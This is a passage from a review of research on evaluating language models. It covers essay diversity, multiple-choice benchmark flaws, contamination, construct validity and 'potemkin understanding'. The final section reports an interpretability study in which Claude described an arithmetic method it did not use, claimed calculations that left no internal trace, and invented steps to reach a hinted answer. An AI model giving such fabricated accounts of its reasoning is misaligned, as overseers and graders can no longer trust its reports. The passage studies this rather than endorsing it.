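The students' claims averaged 0.170 and the models' 0.037, about a fifth as much. The students scored 0.092 for rarity of evidence and the models 0.048. The two groups scored about the same on how deeply the essays developed their arguments, including whether they answered objections. The models scored 0.998 out of 1 for quality, measured as coherence and logic, and the students scored 0.609.

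One of the essays with rare claims argues that people without cars have less stress and get more exercise, then asks how they would get to work in the rain or reach a job in another town. It got 0.75 for quality. An essay that says car-free areas are good for the environment and the community, with Paris and the German district Vauban as examples, got a perfect 1.00.

Inoshita and colleagues found that coherent essays tend to make common claims, and they infer a trade-off from the correlation of −0.67 between quality and rarity. Individual writers probably don't face this trade-off. The models score much higher than the students on quality and much lower on rarity. If the correlation covers both groups together, as it appears to, that difference would produce a correlation of about −0.65 even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. The quality scores also come from GPT-4.1-mini,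 which wrote some of the essays, and they agreed poorly with other models' scores. Most of the remaining essays came from models released in 2023 and early 2024. When the researchers combined all their measures of originality and adjusted for quality, students and models scored about the same.

The comparison is also uneven, because more than a thousand students wrote the student essays while a handful of models wrote the other thousand. If one student wrote the Electoral College essay a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts, those essays would resemble each other too. The same problem arises with admissions essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of 2,200 of them, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. That difference matters to a university whose applicants all use the same model,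 but it is weaker evidence about the quality of any one essay.

A fairer test is whether different models resemble each other more than different people do. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give strikingly similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, with a smaller group comparing it to a weaver.

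Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when they express different ideas (time as a river, time as a thief). The median similarity of such pairs is 0.70 to 0.72, which makes 0.8 less striking than it looks beside the figure of about 0.11 for answers to different requests. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain the whole effect.

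The comparison of time to a river is also common in newer models, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might well do the same if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from paid participants online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

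Two other studies include human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on Reddit in response to the same kind of prompt. The models' plots were more alike than the people's, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic story. That story was close to individual human ones, so someone who read only one example might notice nothing odd.

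Models differ in some ways, including how varied their vocabulary is. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 prompts. On a measure of vocabulary variety, two answers by the same model differed by 21.6 on average, two by different models by 38.2, and two picked at random across all prompts and models by 46.5. Compared with the same-model average, switching models increased the difference about two-thirds as much as picking two answers at random did.

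Post-training may be one reason essays written by language models are so alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared essays that people wrote alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and made a narrower range of points. Those written with GPT-3 were about as varied as the solo essays, though both models contributed similar amounts of text. If this holds for current models, the sameness comes partly from training them to give answers that most people like.

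Writers who rely on a model seem to notice that their work is less distinctive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the essays of people who relied heavily on a model clustered tightly together, apart from those written without one. These people rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than other participants rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

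### What expert readers prefer

A school rubric may be too crude to detect good writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used readers who should be able to recognise it. The study recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

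In the companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from instructions and examples alone. Lay readers thought the AI passages were better written, but they hardly agreed with one another, while the experts agreed moderately well. In explaining their choices, lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, which are roughly the qualities that a school rubric rewards, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

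The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. Experts then preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. On writing quality alone, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that experts chose the AI 58% of the time and general readers 70%. A detector caught 3% of the new AI passages, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. The training had removed habits that put the experts off, such as a high density of clichés. The training and writing together cost a median of $81 per author.

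So the flat style that experts disliked was fairly easy to change, which is evidence against treating a model's default prose as the limit of what it can write. It is weaker evidence about thinking, because the instructions specified in detail what each passage should contain, and neither the writers nor the models had to decide what was worth saying. At 450 words, the passages were also too short to test whether an idea can hold a longer work together. The models were from 2024, and later ones might need less help to win over the experts, or none.

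### Missing thought or an undemanding test

Models may have learned the form of an essay but lack the thinking it is supposed to express. Alternatively, school essays may never have required more than the form from anyone, including students.

The best evidence that the models' essays lack thought is that their claims and plots are so similar, a pattern that also appears in some tests of newer models. But a common claim may also be well considered. Cleaner air is the most obvious reason to ban cars from a city centre, and it may also be the best. Scoring claims by their rarity also rewards silly ones, as long as they are unusual. The Korean models also beat the students on evidence and counterargument, which suggests they can do more than spell correctly.

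There is better evidence that the essay task requires little. Hillocks found a state scoring guide that gave full credit for reasons without evidence, and the Korean rubric has no criterion for whether evidence is true. Teachers' comments also suggest this. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared feedback on students' essays by people and by six models. Commands appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 47% of the human comments. Questions were uncommon in the human comments and scarce in the models'. If graders seldom ask students what follows from an idea, a high mark is weak evidence that a student or a model knows.

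This explains the marks but doesn't establish what the models can do. Hanson complains that most students learn which words go together and little else, and the same could be true of models. Testing this would require tasks that a writer who had learned only the form would do badly.

One such task is an essay on an unusual case, such as a town of 900 people with one bus a day that wants to ban cars. The usual claims about smog and crowded streets don't apply there, and a writer who makes them anyway has not thought about the town. Asking for originality is a weaker test because it shows how models respond to a request for novelty, but not whether they can reason about an unfamiliar town. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to consider which metaphor most language models would choose and then pick another. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number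 of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Questions after the essay would test whether the writer can use the argument. Karjus and colleagues suggest an oral defence or a short section in which students justify their reasoning. The questions should have answers that a grader can check. A writer can answer "Can you say more about your second point?" with another paragraph in the same form. It is harder to give an answer that only sounds right to "If traffic around the car-free zone rose by as much as it fell inside, which of your conclusions would still hold?"

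Asking for a revision would be a third test. A grader could return the essay with two objections, one sound and one mistaken but confidently worded. A writer who understands the argument should change whatever the sound objection undermines, including the conclusion if necessary, and explain why the other objection is wrong. A writer who has learned only the form of an essay might just add a polite sentence about each objection.

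Such a test would need both students and models, matched so that human graders who did not know who wrote the original essays had given them the same marks. If the models did worse than the students, they would have had the form of a good essay without the thinking. If both groups did badly, the essay mark would have been a poor measure of thinking in either. If the models did as well as the best students, the similarity of their essays would be a problem for readers who want variety, but weak evidence that the models cannot think.

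## Multiple-choice knowledge tests, singly and together

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam in seconds and give the same mark every time. Essays have neither advantage, which helps explain why developers so often use multiple-choice tests to show what their models know.

### MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU dates from 2020 and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of its questions come from human exams, such as the GRE and the American medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of correct choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. Some testers read the chosen letter from the model's reply, while others take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so that every question gets an answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, increased the number of options to ten.

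GPQA, from 2023, is also multiple-choice, with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, and people from other fields answered 34% correctly even with web access.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of the same name, meant to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers that models would need. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the test has 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields, some with images or diagrams. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 24% of the text-only questions are multiple choice and 76% require a short answer.

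The best models have little left to gain on the two older tests. *ReThinker* reports that leading models score above 90% on traditional knowledge benchmarks. In September 2026, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reported 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and 88.7% on GPQA for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so the strongest models probably score higher. Models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam when it appeared. *ReThinker* reports about 25% for Grok 4, a mid-2025 model, but models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

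### Credit for ruling out wrong answers

Suppose an exam asks when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War and offers 1066, 1648, 1945 and 2003. A student who knows only that it happened some time between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century will get it right. Examiners write better wrong options than these, but ruling out even some of them helps. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and picks correctly on the rest with probability g, then

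score = k + (1 − k) · g

A candidate who knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores, on average, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. A candidate who knows only 40%, but can rule out two wrong options on the rest before guessing, averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 70%.

Eltahir and colleagues found a way to measure this without writing new questions. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing all five correctly from about one in a thousand to one in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on ruling out three poor alternatives must now rule out nineteen, including the correct answers to the other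 four questions.

All the models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 89.8% to 88.6%, while Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell further on GPQA, from 88.7% to 81.2%. When the researchers filled the longer list with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on a reading test as it had with the original options, so the length of the list was not itself the problem.

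So elimination explains much of a weak model's score but little of the strongest model's. It is a legitimate method, since ruling out a wrong answer takes some knowledge, and mechanics and doctors do it all the time. But they usually have to think of the possibilities first, while a multiple-choice test supplies them.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested models with up to a hundred options. Gemini models remained reliable, but HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0, which had been nearly perfect with a few options, lost about 70 percentage points under the hardest conditions. These two models often chose one of the first few options.

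Ordinary multiple-choice tests also always include the right answer among the options. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five correct answers from each list in the reading test and told the models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still gave an answer to between 87% and 100% of the questions that no longer had one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 17%, and for 38% in a similar test on GPQA. When "none of these" was listed as an option under each reading question, the rates ranged from 10% to 56%, so some of the failure came from not allowing for a missing answer.

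### What the options give away

A wrong option can also look wrong to someone who hasn't read the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option with the question hidden, then tested it on items it had not trained on. To correct for guessing, the last column below gives the share of answers the model would have to know to get its score if it guessed blindly on the rest.

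| Test | Options | Guessing | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, but its options reveal more about the answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell from the originals. Correcting a test may not solve the problem, since the researchers got 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, and 93% on a corrected version called GoldenSwag.

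These figures show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them in a normal test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can read the question may not need the clues.

Not all clues are superficial. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three tests. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while working on ARC. In some, the models used crude tricks. One question was whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. Seeing only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro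 picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the trick stopped working.

More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to infer the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. Inferring a question from its possible answers is arguably harder than answering it. Some models may have remembered the question from training, although no guess matched an original word for word. A model's written explanation may also leave out what determined its answer.

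Some further evidence suggests that crude shortcuts add little to scores. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flawed questions, reports that models do much better on questions they can answer from the options alone. But models were slightly less accurate on the questions the tool flagged as having a real shortcut than on the others. Questions that models can answer from the options alone may simply be easy.

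### Taking the options away

A more direct remedy is to hide the options and have the model write its own answer. Chandak and colleagues did this and used a second language model to compare each answer with the correct one, a method they call answer matching. The second model can match "table salt" with "sodium chloride" without being able to answer the chemistry question itself.

They checked the method on mathematics problems, where a program can verify the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is no better than chance, a very small matching model scored 0.97, and a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the tested model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve without options. On natural-language questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the matching models agreed with human graders nearly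 as well as the graders agreed with each other.

On GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best model tested got about 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking, while several open-weight models that had done well on multiple choice fell. These models were from 2025 or earlier. The drop is probably smaller for the best current models, since Gemini 3.8 Flash lost less than ten points on GPQA with the pooled lists.

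Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models tend to solve a multiple-choice question on their own first, then look for their answer among the options and try again if it isn't there. If a model calculates 48 and the options are 12, 24, 36 and 60, the options show that it made a mistake. A person taking the exam gets the same help, but an engineer calculating a load has no list of options to check against.

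Free answers also have drawbacks. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without the options ("Which of these is a mammal?"), and others have several correct answers. Removing both kinds left less than half of the questions, with a larger share from science and mathematics. Nobody tested whether the matching model would wrongly accept vague answers. Still, the method works well enough that Humanity's Last Exam uses it, and researchers have also removed the options from medical exam questions.

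### Three attempts to find memorised questions

Asking for free-form answers doesn't help if the model saw the question and its answer during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested for this kind of exposure to MMLU in three experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

The first check for contamination was a web search for 513 questions, nine from each subject. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the first five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. They found contamination in 13.8% of all the questions and 18.1% of those in science, mathematics and engineering. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. The researchers estimated that contamination raised scores by about four percentage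 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4, and did not measure what the models gained.

For the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions in two ways, as a plain paraphrase and as an indirect version that described the important people or things without naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points in each.

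Memorisation would produce such a drop, but so would harder questions. A model that reads about "the general who crossed the Alps with elephants" has to identify Hannibal before it can answer. The paper's average drop is also 7.0 points in its results by model but 11.5 in its results by subject, though both should cover the same answers. The paper links the drop in ethics to heavy contamination, but ethics belongs to the humanities, which had the lowest contamination rate in the web search.

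In the third experiment, the models saw a question with either a wrong option or a long word missing and had to supply the missing text. On average, 72.5% of the questions met the paper's threshold for memorisation, but most of that came from two weak signs. The models supplied the missing word 47.4% of the time, but guessing missing words from context is close to what language models are trained to do. They also wrote an option that shared at least half its words with the original 45.8% of the time. They reproduced a wrong option exactly 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence of memorisation, although some of those options were easy to guess, such as 16 after 2, 4 and 8.

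DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing, and never restored a word or an option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. The paper concludes that R1 had memorised the questions in a compressed form. A fault in how its answers were read seems more likely, because R1 is a reasoning model and its long written reasoning would contain many of an option's words without matching it exactly.

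Taken together, the experiments are good evidence that some MMLU questions leaked, but they don't establish how many points the leaks added.

### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

Other benchmarks besides MMLU have problems like these. Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

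Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models, and about a third included a human score for comparison. Multiple choice appeared in 40% of the benchmarks.

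A test score reported without a margin of error can mislead. If a model gets 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 points, so the 95% margin is about four points either way. A new model that scores two points higher than an old one may therefore well be no better.

The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure it without mixing in other skills, such as following a strict answer format.
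3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

Two reviewers who read the same paper often disagreed. Their agreement on a sample of 46 papers was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it counts design faults without measuring how much each one distorts a score.

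### Why scores rise and fall together

Krakauer and others found strong correlations between benchmarks. These are the best argument for taking the scores seriously, because each test has different flaws. If MMLU had leaked and GPQA had not, or if only one of them had answer options that hinted at the right answer, a model that was good only at exploiting such flaws should do well on one test and badly on the other, but this seldom happens.

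In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from 31,554 multiple-choice questions in 14 benchmarks. Their method also takes into account which wrong options a model prefers, since some mistakes are more sensible than others. The estimates correlated at 0.92 with a leaderboard from Arena, a site where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Arena users mostly don't ask multiple-choice questions, so the correlation is evidence from outside the exam format.

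*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from human testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. Abilities estimated on some benchmarks accurately predicted performance on others with the same aim, and 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were enough for a reliable estimate.

Psychologists explain such patterns with a latent factor model, which extends the formula that Sühr and colleagues used for one hidden trait to several hidden abilities. For test i, it is

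scoreᵢ = λᵢ₁ · f₁ + λᵢ₂ · f₂ + … + eᵢ

Each f is one of a test-taker's hidden abilities, each λ is that ability's weight in the test, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to the test, such as confusing wording. If f₁ is knowledge and f₂ is reasoning, a history quiz might have weights of 0.8 for knowledge and 0.1 for reasoning, and a logic puzzle the reverse. A computer searches for the weights that best reproduce the correlations among the scores. A person then names each ability based on which tests have large weights for it.

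The name given to a latent factor can be wrong. In a school with pupils aged five to twelve, scores in reading, arithmetic and long jump will all correlate, because older children are better at all three. A latent factor model would find a strong general ability factor, which would mostly reflect age. Size has much the same effect in language models, because those with more parameters tend to be better at nearly everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with size and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

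Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, tried to deal with this problem in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary latent factor model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and it correlated with model size. Kearns concluded that the general ability reported in earlier studies was mainly a stand-in for size.

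In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences several hidden abilities, which then determine its scores, with room for error. He also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off near 100%. With these changes, he found three main abilities instead of one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, the second involves sarcasm and common sense, and the third requires keeping track of several steps. Each appears at a larger model size than the one before.

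To test predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how scores depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that also uses other benchmark scores and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. His model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

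The switch from a straight line to an S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of size, may have removed the dominant ability. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and it produced nearly the same three abilities (41%, 37% and 14%). Size also doesn't explain all of the agreement between tests. After Kearns removed its effect from each score, the average correlation was still 0.48. Better training data and methods could explain some of the remaining agreement, as could a real shared ability.

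### A network of tested relations

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should specify the correlations they expect before they collect the scores. A nomological network is a map of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955.

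For reasoning, the map might start from a well-tested theory of human abilities. It would list simple tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism, and predict that reasoning scores correlate positively with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build at least two independent tests of each task and check that the results agree. Before using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, they would have to check that models with higher scores do it better.

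Language models have the most trouble meeting the prediction that some scores should *not* correlate. If a model's score on a mathematics test predicts its score on a geography quiz as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test, the scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. The broad agreement between benchmarks therefore makes it harder to say what any one of them measures, even though it seemed to be the best reason to trust them.

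When the scores contradict the theory, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems reasonable, but a theory of human abilities may also not fit language models. For example, people who reason well generally have good working memories, but the two need not go together in a machine.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom raises the more basic objection that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Correlations can't establish this, however large. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary. He also thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, but that talk of abilities is still useful if it helps people predict what a model will do. Prediction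 is probably what matters to anyone deciding whether to use a model.

### What agreement between exams can establish

Agreement between exams is good evidence that scores aren't mostly noise or the result of one leaked test. It also helps predict how a model will do on the next exam. Predicting performance outside exams is harder, because general skill at taking exams would also make the scores agree.

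Suppose 91% of the variance in each exam's scores comes from something all the exams share, so any two exams correlate at 0.91. If the shared part is all knowledge, an exam score correlates with knowledge at √0.91, or 0.95. If half of it is knowledge and the other half is an unrelated knack for exams, the correlation with knowledge is √0.455, or 0.67. If only a tenth is knowledge, the correlation is 0.30. The exams correlate with each other at 0.91 in all three cases, and adding more exams of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the cases.

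The correlation of 0.92 with Arena votes, which don't use the exam format, makes the third case look unlikely, at least if votes reflect knowledge. But voters can also reward a pleasant style, and newer and larger models tend to do better on both measures. Scores on real jobs would better test whether the shared part is useful at work.

Even if exam scores correlated perfectly with performance on real work, they would establish only the order of the models. If every model scored 40 points lower on real laboratory problems than on GPQA, the ranking would stay the same, but a model that scored 90% on GPQA would solve only half of the laboratory problems.

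## Explaining a rule and being able to use it

Many exam questions ask for little more than a definition. This is often enough to test a person, because someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one and write at least a poor one. Language models have read the definition thousands of times, so it is less clear what their repeating it shows about their ability to use it. Researchers have studied this by asking models to apply rules that the models can state or that the question gives them.

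### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start by asking why short exams work for people. Under the leap year rule, for example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. An examiner could ask about any year, but people get this rule wrong in only a few ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year, and others think years ending in 00 never are. Anyone who knows that 1900 was not a leap year and 2000 was can't believe either of these, so two questions are enough to test whether a person understands the rule.

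Suppose a machine has memorised that 1900 was not a leap year and 2000 was, and treats all remaining multiples of 4 as leap years. It passes the exam but gets 2100 wrong. Hardly anyone holds this combination of beliefs, so examiners have no reason to look for it.

Formally, an interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example a 1 if it fits and a 0 if it doesn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that people actually hold,

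f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the villages that were only facades, if it gets everything in S right and still has f ≠ f*. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is a little stricter than necessary, since an exam would also reveal a mistake no human makes if that mistake affected one of its questions, but nobody can count on that without checking.

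To check, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to judge whether examples fitted, to write an example that met certain conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The models got many of these wrong:

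| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an example (guessing gives 50%) | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", but GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, so GPT-4o may have been matching the nearest sounds instead of following the scheme.

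The published figure for judging examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the 28% error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this for making the numbers look bigger, and halves all of them. But the paper doubled only the error rates for judging examples, and the models did get 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong.

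The post's more serious objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions too, as Hanson complained. If people who define a concept correctly also misapply it a fifth of the time, a definition was never a keystone, and the gap between people and models is smaller than the table suggests. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is probably true of the rhyme but less obvious for the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

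A real exam also tests more than definitions. In a simulation, the researchers required several correct judgments as well as a correct definition, then tested whether the model could answer ten further questions about the concept. The stricter entry test helped only modestly. However, a model apparently had to get all ten right to pass, which one with 90% accuracy would do only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The study is good evidence against inferring skill from a correct definition, but weaker evidence against inferring it from exams that require candidates to apply what they know.

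The researchers also tested whether models contradict themselves. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so only about 2% of the time. So this kind of incoherence, the most striking, had nearly disappeared in some models by early 2025.

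In another test, a model that answered an MMLU question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked its answer wrong. Models graded wrongly 31% of the time overall, with rates of 33% for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve a wrong answer. But a vaguely worded question can lead a model to reject its own answer without misunderstanding the concept, so the true rate could be lower.

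Some failures in such tests may come from missing knowledge rather than trouble using it. *KLEAR* (2026), a method for building Korean test questions, is designed to separate the two. It identifies the knowledge that an existing question requires, then generates a new question that requires the same knowledge but more application of it. If a model gets the original question right and the new one wrong, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation.

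### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can also reach the right answer by a method other than the one it explains. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, while it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that it had neither memorised the answer nor used the method children learn at school, the two possibilities they had considered.

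The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so an estimate within a few units of the sum and an exact last digit are enough to give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but have to learn to do it internally without that guidance. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the method. A teacher would give the model's explanation full marks even though it is a poor guide to what the model did.

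The model's answer was right, and its method works for other sums. The part of the network that handled "6 and 9" was also active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic exercises, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal that started around 1960. There the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part that handles "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The use of the same component in sums and citations is fairly good evidence that the model has a transferable skill and can add, even if it explains its method wrongly. Adults who know 6 + 9 by heart might also explain it by counting up from 9, and that doesn't mean they can't add.

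The finding matters more for exams that give marks for working. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led there. A grader who sees only the written steps can't easily tell these cases apart.

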